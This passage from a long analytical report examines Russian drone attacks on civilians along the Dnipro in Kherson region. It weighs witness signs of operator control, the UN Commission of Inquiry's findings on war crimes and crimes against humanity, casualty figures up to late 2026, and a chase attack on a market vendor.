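| Unbroken video without a loss-of-signal warning | The operator needs the picture to aim and the command link to steer | The picture fails, or a warning such as "Failsafe" or "RXLOSS" appears |

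Pursuit and late changes of course are the strongest signs a witness on the ground can report that a drone is being steered, because both require it to respond to the target's position. Hovering is weaker evidence because a frightened person looking up may not be able to tell whether a small drone is holding its position or drifting slowly downwind. A louder engine can also mislead, since a drone diving out of control may briefly sound like one an operator is speeding up.

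The video and command links can fail separately, so a continuous picture does not prove that the operator could still steer. The absence of an on-screen warning indicates that they could, provided that whoever published the clip did not crop the warning out.

A second drone filming from nearby is another sign, because it suggests that somebody expected the strike. When a drone drops munitions, the researchers also check whether its camera was pointing straight down, as it was in the footage of Pavlenko.

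In their summary, Poberezhnyi and colleagues rightly describe the signs as additional data and "not as sufficient proof". The signs help to establish whether someone was controlling the drone, but they are little evidence of who that person believed the target to be.

### Thirteen attacks

Truth Hounds interviewed 39 survivors and witnesses between January and July 2025. Interviewees described the drone's behaviour in detail for 13 attacks, 12 of which had civilian targets. Witnesses mentioned at least two signs of intent, but Poberezhnyi and colleagues do not make clear whether this applies to all 13 attacks or only to the 12.

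The researchers never say that the market crash is one of the 13 cases, even in their Ukrainian edition, Truth Hounds (2025). It may seem to be the thirteenth because they introduce it as an exception soon after giving these figures, and because the woman in the aisle described the drone's fall in some detail. But the remaining case is only known to differ from the other 12 in that its target was not counted as civilian. The drone may have had no target, as in a crash, or it may have attacked something military. The figures therefore should not be read as 12 deliberate attacks and one accident.

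Two of the attacks show how the researchers use the signs. On 14 February 2025, in the village of Vyshchetarasivka, a man watched a one-way drone approach a broken-down bus, turn away and then head for his car. He ran, heard a very loud buzzing and saw the drone hit the car near the fuel tank. The change of target is good evidence of steering. His photographs show a hole a few centimetres above the tank, which supports his account of where the drone struck. The only evidence that the drone accelerated is his memory.

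On 30 November 2024, a woman walking to work in Kherson saw a drone descending above her and ran to a bus stop where three other people were standing. She heard the drone descend very low, then heard a click like the bolt of a gun and felt a sharp pain in her left arm. The researchers interpret her testimony as describing both hovering and descent, but the words they quote describe only the descent.

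The proportion of 12 out of 13 is weak evidence about drone strikes in general. Even if the 13 cases were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of civilian targets would run from about 64 per cent to almost 100 per cent. But the researchers sought out people who had been through drone attacks and then kept the cases with detailed descriptions. This selection favours deliberate attacks, because a witness can describe much more about a drone that chases somebody down a street than about one that drops out of the sky.

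### The killing of Oleh Melnyk

On 27 October 2024 Oleh Melnyk left a shop in Dmytrivka, a village on the Dnipro estuary, and rode home on his moped. A one-way drone that had been flying over the village began to follow him. He turned left off the main street towards his house, and the drone turned after him. It caught up with him after he had arrived and stopped the moped, and exploded, killing him. Poberezhnyi and colleagues learned of the chase from a member of Melnyk's family and put its length at about 200 metres.

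The drone's pursuit of Melnyk is the clearest sign of human control. None of the usual failures would make a drone follow a man along a street and around a corner, then hit him. Guidance software that locks on to a target might in principle do this, but someone would normally have had to select Melnyk first. The researchers mention no video, second drone or change in engine sound, so the case for control rests on the route. If the relative's account is accurate, the route makes an accident very unlikely.

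The account also suggests the operator may have waited. A moped travelling at 30 km/h covers 200 metres in 24 seconds. Most Russian drones flown through video goggles could reach 70 to 120 km/h by early 2025, so this one could probably have caught him sooner, depending on how far behind it started. The operator may have preferred a stationary target, as with the cars in Kherson.

The known facts involve a shop, a moped and a house, and none of them suggests that Melnyk was a soldier. They don't show what the operator believed about him. The operator could have had other information or mistaken him for somebody else.

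### Soldiers in civilian clothes

Mistaken identity is a serious possibility along the river because some soldiers there look like civilians. Many Ukrainian soldiers take off their uniforms when off duty and use ordinary cars to attract less attention from drones. A resident of Pokrovske, in the Nikopol district, told Poberezhnyi and colleagues that soldiers living in the neighbouring yard wore civilian clothes and changed into uniform only in the evening, before leaving on a mission.

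Soldiers who wear civilian clothes are not necessarily breaking the law. Article 44(3) of Additional Protocol I requires them to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for one, but not to wear uniform at all times. The Protocol does forbid pretending to be a civilian in order to kill or wound an enemy. Soldiers remain lawful targets when off duty, so an operator who attacks a man in civilian clothes may sometimes be attacking someone the law allows him to attack.

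Military positions add to the confusion. Artillery and drone crews work from fortifications above the river, and jamming and air defence teams are stationed along the bank. The researchers found that Ukrainian forces set up their positions outside densely populated areas. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, reported positions throughout Kherson city, but the two findings cover different areas.

The attack on Andrii Pietukhov, a volunteer who evacuated people and animals, could plausibly have been an honest mistake. On 4 April 2025 he was driving two residents and several dogs out of Antonivka when a one-way drone hit the bonnet of his van. The van was black with a jammer on the roof, and he had a camouflaged bulletproof vest. That night a channel linked to a Russian drone unit called him a serviceman and cited the van's equipment. Two days later it acknowledged that he was a volunteer, but criticised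 him for driving a "military van".

The first operator may have believed the van was military. That excuse is harder to apply to the two drones that hit it next, because by then the driver and his passengers had left it and hidden in nearby houses. But an operator who believed the van was military would still have had a reason to finish destroying it.

A drone operator cannot use the camera to correct a mistake made in choosing the target before the flight. In August 2024 a Polish volunteer, Krystian Machnik, published a video he had filmed a year earlier from a rented flat in Nikopol. Two days later a one-way drone flew into the flat and injured an 81-year-old woman inside. A Russian channel thanked the people who had identified the right window and implied that Machnik was a soldier. The operator hit the intended window, but Machnik was a civilian and had long since left.

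Other evidence suggests that crews can recognise civilians when they look for them. In May 2025 the channel of the Russian drone unit Phobos published part of a pilot's report that noted heavy civilian traffic and a risk of hitting civilians. The channel used the report to argue that the unit's pilots chose their targets selectively. Yet by June the channel had also published 14 videos that referred to the "red zone" and to destroying all vehicles inside it. Most of the targets had no visible connection with the army. A crew that attacks every vehicle in an area isn't trying to distinguish civilians from soldiers, so mistaken identity doesn't explain its attacks on civilians.

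That explanation fits Kherson better than Dmytrivka or Nikopol, because the channels describe a zone along the river around Kherson and rarely cover attacks on the estuary or near Nikopol.

An operator in doubt must treat the person as a civilian. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said this applies only if substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed. Even on that reading, the operator has to make the assessment. An operator cannot justify attacking a man on a moped by pointing out that some men on mopeds are soldiers. The operator needs evidence about that particular man, such as seeing him carry a weapon or leave a known military position, and without it must keep watching or let him go.

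### Limits of the method

People who hear a drone run for cover. Poberezhnyi and colleagues acknowledge that this saves lives but makes it hard to notice details. Interviewers' questions may also alter witnesses' memories. The group advises interviewers to ask whether a drone turned, sped up or hovered, and someone who has just survived an explosion may agree too readily. Asking open questions first would reduce this risk.

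The list may go out of date as crews change their equipment and failsafe settings. The researchers also offer no test of how well it works. One test would be to give the list to people who had watched flights by Ukrainian crews, including some in which the operator had lost control, and see how often they could tell whether the operator was in control.

Truth Hounds is a Ukrainian organisation documenting attacks on Ukraine, and the experts who helped with the technical sections serve in the Ukrainian armed forces. It could not carry out fieldwork in occupied territory, so it did not apply the same signs to Ukrainian strikes there. These are reasons to check its broader claims about Russian policy against other investigations. But a group interested only in accusing Russia would have had no reason to publish its conclusion about the market crash, which contradicted Ukrainian officials and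 cleared the Russian operator of a deliberate attack.

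## The UN Commission of Inquiry's findings on the campaign

A drone's flight path can show that its operator meant to hit something, but not whether a commander wanted the attack. Investigators have to compare many strikes to find that out. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine has done this on a larger scale than anyone else. Its three members are Erik Møse, a Norwegian judge, Pablo de Greiff, a Colombian expert on transitional justice, and Vrinda Grover, an Indian human rights lawyer.

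For its May 2025 paper, the Commission also read over 600 Telegram posts, and it found attacks along more than 100 km of the right bank in Kherson region. The October 2025 report drew on 226 interviews, up from 91, and twice as many geolocated videos. By then the Commission had found the same kinds of attack along more than 300 km of river and estuary in Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions.

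The evidence on drones grew less than these totals suggest. The 226 interviews cover the period since the Commission's previous report to the General Assembly, in autumn 2024, so they probably include many of the 91. They also include people whom Russian authorities had expelled from occupied Zaporizhzhia region, and it is unclear how many interviewees spoke about drones. The finding that the attacks covered a larger area is firmer, because it rests on cases in named villages. In November 2024, a drone dropped an explosive on people collecting humanitarian aid in Solonchaky, in Mykolaiv region. It injured six people, including a 30-year-old man handing out the aid, who later died.

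The Commission's October 2025 report remains its fullest account of the drone campaign, and in 2026 it turned mostly to other subjects. In March it reported on deported children, unfair trials and military recruitment, and interviewed Russian deserters about how commanders treat their soldiers, but added no findings on the drones. Its October 2026 report covers strikes on the power grid and the trafficking of foreign recruits, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026).

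### From single strikes to a pattern

The Commission first investigated attacks on individual victims. In January 2025, a 33-year-old man walking in Kherson saw a drone following him and hid under a tree. The drone stopped above him, and he jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which wounded his leg in five places. A Russian channel posted video of the attack on 11 January. Investigators interviewed the man and matched his account to the footage. In other cases, they also collected death certificates and medical reports.

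Two UN bodies documented some of the same attacks. The Commission interviewed a woman who lost an eye when a drone hit her car in Antonivka in September 2024, killing her 60-year-old husband. The monitoring mission's *Deadly Drones* includes a still from footage of an attack on a car in Antonivka on 2 September that killed a 60-year-old doctor and injured his wife. The Telegram post that the Commission reproduced has the same date, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same attack.

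By May 2025 the Commission had found attacks in Kherson city and 16 other places, over more than ten months and often daily. It called the attacks widespread because of the number of victims and the size of the area, and systematic because crews repeatedly used the same methods. Either finding would be enough for a crime against humanity, provided that the attacks also followed a policy.

The later cases give more evidence of planning. Witnesses told the Commission about attacks on houses in which one drone broke a hole in the roof, a second dropped an explosive through it, and others hovered overhead to keep people from putting out the fire. On 8 July 2025 a drone flew through a window in Dobra Nadiia, a village in Dnipropetrovsk region, and started a fire with an incendiary device. The owner and her neighbours tried to put it out but had to stop when another drone arrived. Unlike chasing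 a cyclist, which an operator might do on impulse, sending several drones to burn down a house takes some coordination, at least among the crews involved.

### The standard of proof

The Commission does not state its standard of proof in either drone report. In 2022 it found "reasonable grounds to conclude" that an array of war crimes had taken place in Ukraine, according to Global Issues' *‘Undeniable need for accountability’ in Ukraine as violations mount* (2022). UN inquiries commonly use this standard, which roughly means that reliable and consistent information would lead a careful person to believe that the events happened.

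Judges at the International Criminal Court need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant. They need "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The Commission's conclusions are therefore closest to the standard for a warrant, although a warrant also requires evidence against a particular person. Nobody cross-examined the Commission's witnesses, and Russia supplied no evidence.

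The Commission often writes more confidently than this standard requires. In May it wrote that the footage "leaves no doubt" that the attackers intended to target civilians. That may be fair for a pursuit filmed in daylight, but it does not automatically justify the same certainty about the finding of a policy. For that finding, the Commission had to infer the intentions of people who appear in none of the videos from many separate attacks.

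| Finding | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| War crime of intentionally attacking civilians | Concluded | Concluded for a larger area |
| War crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects | No separate conclusion | Concluded |
| Murder as a crime against humanity | Concluded | Concluded for a larger area |
| Acts or threats meant primarily to spread terror | Concluded | Concluded |
| War crime of outrages upon personal dignity | Concluded | Recalled from May |
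| Forcible transfer as a crime against humanity | "May have" been committed | Concluded |

### Attacks on civilians and murder

The finding of intentional attacks rests mainly on what operators could see. Buses, for example, are large and keep to known routes. *Deadly Drones* describes footage, reviewed by the monitoring mission, in which drones followed buses along their regular routes in Kherson and dropped munitions through the ventilation window in the roof. An operator who could aim at that window almost certainly saw that the target was a bus. The Commission recorded that in September 2024 a channel posted a video of an explosive going off beside a bus and praised "our hunters".

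In October the Commission added attacks on civilian objects, including houses, substations, water installations and wind turbines. The evidence is strongest for the houses. One woman said she could not hang out her laundry because it would show operators that people lived there. A substation that supplies an army can be a lawful target even if no soldiers are near it, so the Commission's statement that it found no military presence at the targets does not settle whether the attacks on power equipment were lawful. But the channels repeatedly claimed that "all objects of critical infrastructure" were legitimate targets, whereas the law requires an attacker to assess each object individually.

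For murder to count as a crime against humanity, the killer must also know of the wider attack on civilians. An operator in Kherson almost certainly knew of it, because channels close to the drone units posted new strikes almost every day. The argument is weakest on the remaining requirement, that the attack follow a policy.

### Terror and humiliation

Attacks violate the rule against terror if their primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The Commission inferred this purpose from the range of targets, the frequency of the attacks and the threats that accompanied them. One channel's description read "We instil fear in the Kherson direction". Announcements that taxi drivers were next also suggest an intent to terrorize, since they would be of little use to a pilot who wanted only to kill soldiers.

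The posts may reflect only the purpose of the people running the channels, who may not have chosen the targets. The Commission found in October that the attacks served a policy of driving people out. This is compatible with terror being their primary purpose, because frightening people is a way of making them leave. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted several Bosnian Serb leaders of terrorising civilians in besieged Sarajevo, held that terror need not be the only purpose if it is the main one. The Commission cites one of those judgments, against Dragomir Milošević.

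The Commission concluded that posting footage of civilians being killed and injured was itself a war crime because it violated their dignity. People who edit and upload the clips could therefore be liable even if they never flew a drone. This second crime can take place hours or days after the attack, when nobody can claim to have acted in haste. According to the Commission, one video of a burning house from December 2024 carried the message "We burned another house" and a picture of a pig's nose.

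### Driving people out

In May the Commission wrote only that Russian forces "may have committed" forcible transfer. In October the Commission concluded that they had.

Forcible transfer means making people leave a place where they are lawfully present, by expulsion or other coercion, without grounds permitted under international law. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, which sets out what prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove, fear of violence can count as coercion even if soldiers do not physically remove anyone. The Commission cites the court's 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander. The judgment supports the Commission's reading of the law but is not an exact precedent, because Ntaganda's fighters entered the villages that people fled, while Russian troops are driving people out of places they do not hold, on the other side of a river.

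The new evidence in October mostly concerned homes and the services people need to live in them. Drones hit generators and electrical transformers, and a man in Dnipropetrovsk region said they arrived within 15 to 20 minutes after repair work was spotted. In one Kherson village, drones repeatedly attacked the last working public service, a shelter where people charged their phones and used the internet. A woman in Dniprovske, in Mykolaiv region, lost her house in August 2025 after the third drone strike on it. According to the Commission, some residents had accepted the danger and left only after drones struck their houses. Their accounts are the best evidence that drones caused people to leave, because these residents had already stayed despite other dangers.

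Channels had been telling people to leave since August 2024. The Commission recorded a post from early October 2024 that warned residents to "get out of the city before the leaves fall". In May 2025, another post promised that Kherson would be taken apart "brick by brick".

The Commission wrote that "thousands" had fled, without giving a more precise figure, and acknowledged that artillery had caused part of the destruction. Nobody can say how many people would have stayed under shelling alone, but the finding does not depend on that number. It requires that coercion made people leave, and the drones need not have been the only cause. It is harder to show that the people who directed the drones wanted this result, and that again depends on the evidence of a policy.

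### Attacks on ambulances

Ambulances carry markings meant to be recognised at a distance, so attacks on them are harder to explain as mistaken identity. According to *Deadly Drones*, the monitoring mission counted at least 29 drone attacks on ambulances and emergency workers across the front-line regions up to April 2025, which killed two people and injured 34.

In October 2024, shelling injured a 50-year-old woman in the village of Veletenske. A drone hit the ambulance that came for her, so a second ambulance was sent. She told the Commission that another drone then dropped an explosive that missed and landed near her, and dropped a second on the front of the new ambulance. The nurse escaped from the fire, but the driver burned to death. The following month, in Stanislav, a drone injured a man on a moped, and two more explosives fell on an ambulance while its crew was giving him first aid.

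Carrying wounded soldiers would not have made the ambulances lawful targets, because the laws of war also protect wounded soldiers and the vehicles that carry them. A medical vehicle loses its protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy, and then normally only after a warning is ignored.

The channels issued what they called a warning to emergency services responding to strikes: "You will become a priority target. Guaranteed." The Commission found this text, with variations, beside videos of attacks on first responders. It is a threat to attack people because they are helping the wounded, so it has none of the legal effect of a warning.

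The attacks also make other injuries more deadly. In September 2024 a drone wounded a couple walking home in Poniativka. The woman tried to stop her husband's bleeding with a T-shirt, but the danger from drones delayed the ambulance, and he died before it arrived. In July 2025, according to the Commission, one repaired ambulance in Kherson region lasted 12 days before it was hit again. The attacks have continued, and on 6 October 2026 drones injured six civilians in Kherson, three of them medics, according to Regionews.UA's *У Херсоні через атаки дронів постраждали шестеро цивільних, серед них троє медиків* (2026).

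### What the "red zone" posts establish

Of the public evidence, posts about the red zone come closest to a statement of targeting rules. On 30 July 2024 a channel announced that any movement in the zone was a target. On 6 October another post included a map and described destroying "any transport" as one of the teams' main objectives. The Commission measured the red area on one such map at about 45.5 square kilometres and found that the attacks covered a larger area. On 1 December a channel posted the words "Everything that moves will be destroyed" with a video of a drone attacking three civilians as they repaired a roof.

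The posts match the attacks, which is good evidence that the administrators knew what the crews were doing but weaker evidence that the posts were orders. An administrator may have been passing on an instruction, describing what crews already did or exaggerating for his followers. In May 2025 one administrator wrote that each sector of the city now had its own tasks and "designated teams". If true, this would show a high degree of organisation, but the Commission does not separately confirm it.

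The most active of the channels had over 50,000 followers and had posted attacks or threats almost every day since late August 2024. The Commission found that it was registered with Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator, as Russian law requires of channels with more than 10,000 subscribers. The authorities therefore had a record of the channel and could have acted against it, though registration does not mean that the state approved the posts.

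### Orders, pattern and tolerance

Neither drone report quotes an order to attack civilians or an intercepted conversation between commanders. The evidence about who was in charge is better.

In May the Commission confirmed that the 18th Combined Arms Army and the "Dnepr" Group of Forces, a larger formation, were operating in Kherson region. It also identified some of their commanders and drone units. By October it had identified individual operators and found that their units all belonged to the "Dnepr" Group, under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. He reports to General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff and commander of all Russian troops in Ukraine.

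When Russia's defence minister visited the group's headquarters in July 2025, Teplinsky told him about a drone control system that let the group use drones "according to a unified plan" and "keep track of their usage". Teplinsky was presenting his own work to his minister, so he may have overstated how well the system worked. His account also does not show that anyone could track drones centrally in 2024, when many of the documented attacks took place. But the briefing made it much harder for the group's leadership to argue that drone crews acted without its knowledge.

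Civilian officials also supported the crews. Volodymyr Saldo, the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson region, announced in September 2024 that he had given drones to soldiers on the left bank. The Commission reports that he advertised for recruits to a drone unit in 2025. The handover shows that he helped supply the campaign, but giving drones to an army at war is not evidence of a plan to kill civilians.

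The Commission infers a policy from this evidence. Crews across a wide area used the same methods for over a year, somebody kept supplying them with drones and explosives, and publicity encouraged the attacks. The Commission also knew of no steps by the Russian authorities to stop the attacks. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, inaction alone does not prove a policy, and a state or organisation normally has to actively promote or encourage an attack. Deliberate inaction can count in exceptional cases, if its aim is to encourage the attack.

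Another possible explanation for the similar attacks along the whole river is that crews copied each other's methods from Telegram and competed for attention while their commanders ignored the attacks. This explains less well why crews used several drones in sequence to burn houses, or why crews in three regions under one command attacked the same range of targets. Even if it is correct, commanders kept supplying crews who publicly boasted of killing civilians. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the "Dnepr" Group had a policy of at least encouraging the attacks. It does not show that Gerasimov or anyone in the Kremlin ordered them.

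The Commission's descriptions of the policy behind the attacks vary. In May it referred both to an "organisational policy" and to a "coordinated state policy" of murder. In October it wrote of an "organizational policy" of attacking civilians and a "coordinated policy" of driving them out. Either an organisational or a state policy is enough for a crime against humanity, but a state policy implicates many more people. The Commission named Vladimir Putin, Gerasimov and two defence ministers as responsible for planning and organising the strikes against the power grid, according to h.ua's *Комісія ООН назвала удари Росії по енергетиці України воєнними злочинами* (2026). The drone reports mention Gerasimov only as Teplinsky's superior.

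### Whether superiors corrected the operators

Superiors can correct an operator only if they know what he did and want him to stop.

Command responsibility does not require an order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The attacks in Kherson were easy to learn about, since anyone with a phone could watch them and the Commission sent Russia questions about them.

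Commanders may have disciplined some crews without UN investigators seeing it. The Phobos unit's report on heavy civilian traffic suggests that at least some pilots recorded the risk to civilians. But the attacks intensified in 2025 and the channels kept posting them, so any discipline had little visible effect.

Russian commanders have the means to make soldiers obey. Of the 85 deserters the Commission interviewed for its March 2026 report, 61 had experienced, witnessed or known of violence by commanders against their own men. Commanders had soldiers beaten, held in pits, tied to trees or shot, mostly for refusing to join assaults or for retreating. The response was milder in at least two cases of sexual violence against civilians. In one, superiors responded to the victim's complaint with denial and threats. In another, the perpetrators were briefly detained and released.

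These accounts come from men who had reason to run away, and nothing indicates that any of them flew drones. They still suggest that the problem is less a lack of discipline than what commanders choose to punish. An operator in such an army who refused to attack a civilian might have more to fear from his superiors than one who obeyed.

A temporary ceasefire in October 2026 around Oleshky, an occupied town across the river from Kherson, gives more direct evidence that the attacks could be stopped. While it lasted, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, only from mines (*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026*, 2026). The region averaged between three and four civilian casualties a day that month, so a lull of a day or two could have been chance. A longer lull would be hard to explain unless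 crews had held their fire, and they are unlikely to have done that together without instructions.

In August 2026 the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, filmed himself on the road from Mykolaiv to Kherson. He said that "easily available means to kill are outstripping accountability", according to JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians threatens Ukraine* (2026). By Teplinsky's account, the means of control in Kherson had also improved, but there was no sign that he used them to protect civilians.

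### Videos chosen by the attackers

The Commission relied on footage from Russian channels, which biases its evidence but does little to weaken its findings about individual attacks. The videos show what the operators saw, and people close to the attackers published them against their own legal interest. The main risk is editing, since a clip could begin just after a man had put down a rifle. Interviews with survivors reduce that risk in the cases where investigators found them.

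The bias matters more for general claims about how well operators could see. The Commission found that operators had a clear view in hundreds of videos, but blurred footage of a strike at dusk is less useful as propaganda and so less likely to be published.

The videos are also a poor sample of targets. Administrators might favor videos of civilian victims to spread fear, or leave out the most embarrassing cases. The Commission did not try to calculate the share of drone strikes that hit civilians, and its finding that attacks on civilians were widespread requires only that there were many.

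The publication of attack footage is part of the evidence for the finding of a policy, because it shows that people close to the units encouraged the attacks. But it also draws attention to the units that boast most. Units that publish little might behave better, or they might behave just as badly without publicising it.

The monitoring mission verifies deaths and injuries whether or not a video exists, so its casualty records provide a check on the videos the channels posted. By April 2025 it had counted at least 83 people killed and 638 injured by short-range drones while on foot, bicycle or moped, in circumstances where it thought operators should have recognised them as civilians. *Deadly Drones* reports that the mission also found at least 237 attacks on civilian cars and buses that caused casualties. These figures cover all the front-line regions and cannot establish what each operator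 intended, but they show that the harm to civilians is not just an impression created by the channels' choice of videos.

### Casualties up to late 2026

The available counts cover different areas, periods and weapons, so they cannot be added together. The Commission uses figures supplied by Ukrainian prosecutors and local officials. The monitoring mission publishes only casualties it has verified, so its totals are minimums. Its totals for May 2026 appear in United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026).

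| Source | Area and weapon | Period | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian prosecutors, cited by the Commission | Kherson and Beryslav districts, drones | June 2024 to 10 March 2025 | 146 | 1,405 |
| Local authorities, cited by the Commission | Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions, short-range drones | July 2024 to October 2025 | Over 200 | Over 2,000 |
| *Deadly Drones* | Antonivka and Dniprovskyi district, short-range drones | January 2024 to April 2025 | 64 | 728 |
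| United Nations in Ukraine | Ukraine, short-range drones | May 2026 | 64 | 539 |
| UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine | Ukraine, short-range drones | October 2026 | 68 | 380 |
| UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine | Kherson region, all weapons | October 2026 | 6 | 105 |

The prosecutors' figures are plausible when compared with the monitoring mission's total of 179 killed and 1,481 injured in Kherson region up to April 2025. The two organisations used different methods but reached similar numbers, although the mission's total covers a larger area and a longer period.

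Short-range drones no longer dominate the national casualty figures. In October 2026 they caused 19 per cent of civilian casualties, while long-range missiles and drones caused 55 per cent, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. Civilian deaths from all weapons are still rising. The mission counted 2,957 between January and October 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, as its head, Danielle Bell, pointed out in the mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

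Kherson's October figures were lower than in previous months, and the mission thinks the ceasefire may be part of the reason. But the region's governor put the number of drone attacks at up to 6,500 a week, according to *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026). That is about eight times the weekly average in the governor's count for the summer of 2024, when drones killed seven people and injured 112 in 30 days. Casualties have clearly not grown in proportion. However, 6,500 is a peak, many residents have left, and those who remain have learned to hide, so the comparison doesn't show that operators have become more careful.

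### Russia's position and its accusations against Ukraine

Russian officials deny that their forces target civilians but have not answered the Commission's evidence. Russia does not recognise the Commission, which says that by March 2026 Russia had left 39 written requests for access, information and meetings unanswered. The denial is also hard to reconcile with a registered channel's description of any transport in the red zone as a legitimate target. The two would be consistent only if staying in the zone ended a person's civilian status, which it does not do under the law.

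Russia also accuses Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in Kherson region. The Commission cites an April 2025 briefing by Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, as one example. Investigators wrote to the Russian authorities, searched for material online and interviewed people who had left the occupied areas, none of whom had directly witnessed a drone attack on a civilian target. Investigators could not enter the territory, and they feared for the safety of witnesses still living there. In October the Commission said that it did not have enough evidence to draw conclusions.

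The accusations therefore remain unresolved, and there is good reason to take some of them seriously. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reports that, up to April 2025, the monitoring mission verified 334 deaths and 2,353 injuries from short-range drones in territory held by Ukraine, and 61 deaths and 282 injuries in territory occupied by Russia. These numbers do not show whether Ukrainian operators hit civilians deliberately, carelessly or while attacking soldiers nearby.

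Video might help show whether Ukrainian drone crews also committed crimes, but *Deadly Drones* notes that the monitoring mission had no Ukrainian drone footage from occupied territory to review because nobody had made it public. Russian crimes are easier to prove because Russian footage has been published, but the lack of public Ukrainian footage does not show that Ukrainian crews committed none.

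Lack of access also leaves a large gap between what Russia claims and what the UN can confirm. For October 2026, Russian authorities reported at least 90 people killed and 306 injured in occupied territory. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified 12 killed and 18 injured in the same territory and said it could not check the vast majority of the allegations. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, and some may be real casualties that no independent investigator can reach. Russia could narrow the gap by letting investigators in.

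The most serious of these accusations concerns Khorly, a village on the Black Sea coast in occupied Kherson region. Saldo said Ukrainian drones struck a café and hotel there during New Year celebrations in 2026, killing at least 24 people. The Ukrainian military responded that it attacks only military targets. Khorly is roughly 80 km from Kherson city, so short-range drones launched from the right bank could not normally have reached it.

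To judge the strike, an investigator would need to know who was in the building, what the attackers believed about them and whether anyone was watching through a camera when the drones arrived. The Commission did not address the strike in its March 2026 report.

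## The attack on a vegetable seller in August 2026 and the prosecution of operators

On the morning of 4 August 2026, a 52-year-old man from Mykolaiv region was setting up a vegetable stall beside his van at a market in north-eastern Kherson. Officials have given only his first name, Yurii. He had put up an umbrella and started unloading boxes when he and his wife heard a drone, which flew in low from bushes behind the market. His wife ran. The drone turned towards Yurii, who held up some garlic to its camera and pointed to his vegetables. It chased him around the van for nearly 40 seconds, according to The Standard's *Ukrainian man survives drone hunt in Kherson market after 40 second chase*, and exploded as he dived for cover behind the van.

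The Kyiv Independent's *'It started flying right at me'* (2026) quotes him speaking from a hospital bed: "I was showing the drone, 'Look there are vegetables'". He had concussion and shrapnel wounds in his back and both legs. The explosion also destroyed his van, according to Ynetnews.

Supporters of human control argue that a human operator guarantees there will be someone to hold responsible. Yurii's case is a good test of that claim because hardly anyone doubts that a person attacked him, yet nobody has publicly named that person.

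### The footage and the Russian response

Kherson's police published a video of the attack the same day. Reuters, in a report carried by Country News, confirmed the place by matching the buildings, road layout and vegetation to satellite and archive images, but did not confirm the date. The police and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, gave the date. There is little reason to doubt it, since a Russian channel soon defended the attack, accepting that it had happened.

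It is less clear who filmed it. Reuters found that the video appeared on a Kherson Telegram channel before the police shared it, and described its origin as unclear. Korabelov.info's *Survived a hunt by an FPV drone in Kherson* (2026) cites a report that a Russian source circulated it first. The video shows the drone, so another camera must have filmed it. If that camera was on a second Russian drone, somebody expected the strike and wanted a recording. Footage from a bystander's phone or a security camera would not be evidence of planning. Investigators had the operator's own view of the attack on Anastasia Pavlenko, but this video does not provide one.

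Russia's defence ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to GDN Online. The channel that defended the attack, "From Mariupol to the Carpathians", claimed without offering evidence that Yurii's vehicle had carried military cargo and that he had links to the Ukrainian armed forces. Its post ended, in Korabelov.info's translation, "We continue. The pig is alive."

The claim about cargo does not explain the attack well. A parked van is an easy target, and an operator who wanted to destroy it had no reason to spend 40 seconds chasing the man beside it. The channel had used a similar excuse in October 2025, when it published footage of a drone hitting a truck in a United Nations aid convoy and described the load as "dual-use cargo", as reported in The Insider's *Russian pro-war channel publishes footage of drones striking humanitarian UN convoy*.

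### What the operator could know

Sybiha argued that the pilot would have known the target was a civilian, according to SABC News' *Video shows drone attacking market vendor, Ukraine accuses Russia*. In *The human safari*, Poberezhnyi (2026) makes the stronger, general claim that "the operator sees everything."

The operator probably could not have identified the garlic. Many one-way drones send back an analogue picture about 700 pixels wide, through a lens with a field of view of roughly 120 degrees. At a distance of ten metres, the picture covers a width of about 35 metres, or 5 centimetres per pixel. A bulb of garlic would appear as one pale dot, and a handful as a few. Nobody has established which camera this drone carried, and a digital one could have shown more. But even a poor camera would have shown the van, the umbrella, the boxes on the ground and a man with his arm raised.

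Yurii's behaviour therefore matters more than what he was holding. He faced the drone and signalled to it. He told reporters that he wanted the operator to see that he was an unarmed civilian and was not trying to film the aircraft. His worry was sensible because an operator may mistake a person with a phone for a spotter. After the attack, police repeated their advice to take shelter instead of filming drones.

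Yurii did not need to signal to be legally protected. He was a civilian at a market, and an operator in doubt had to presume so. But his gesture is evidence of the operator's state of mind. A reckless operator attacks without finding out who the target is. Here the target was trying to tell him, and he had most of a minute to notice. A defence lawyer could still argue that the picture was poor, that the operator was concentrating on steering, or that he took the gesture for a trick. These explanations are harder to believe after a long chase at close range than after a single fast dive.

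Press descriptions of the video mention Yurii running and dodging, but the detail that he held up garlic comes from his own account. A pseudonymous commentary on the Northern Irish politics site Slugger O'Toole (2026) states that a person watching the drone's feed saw him do it. That is a reasonable inference, but only the drone's recording or the operator could confirm it.

### The responsibility gap

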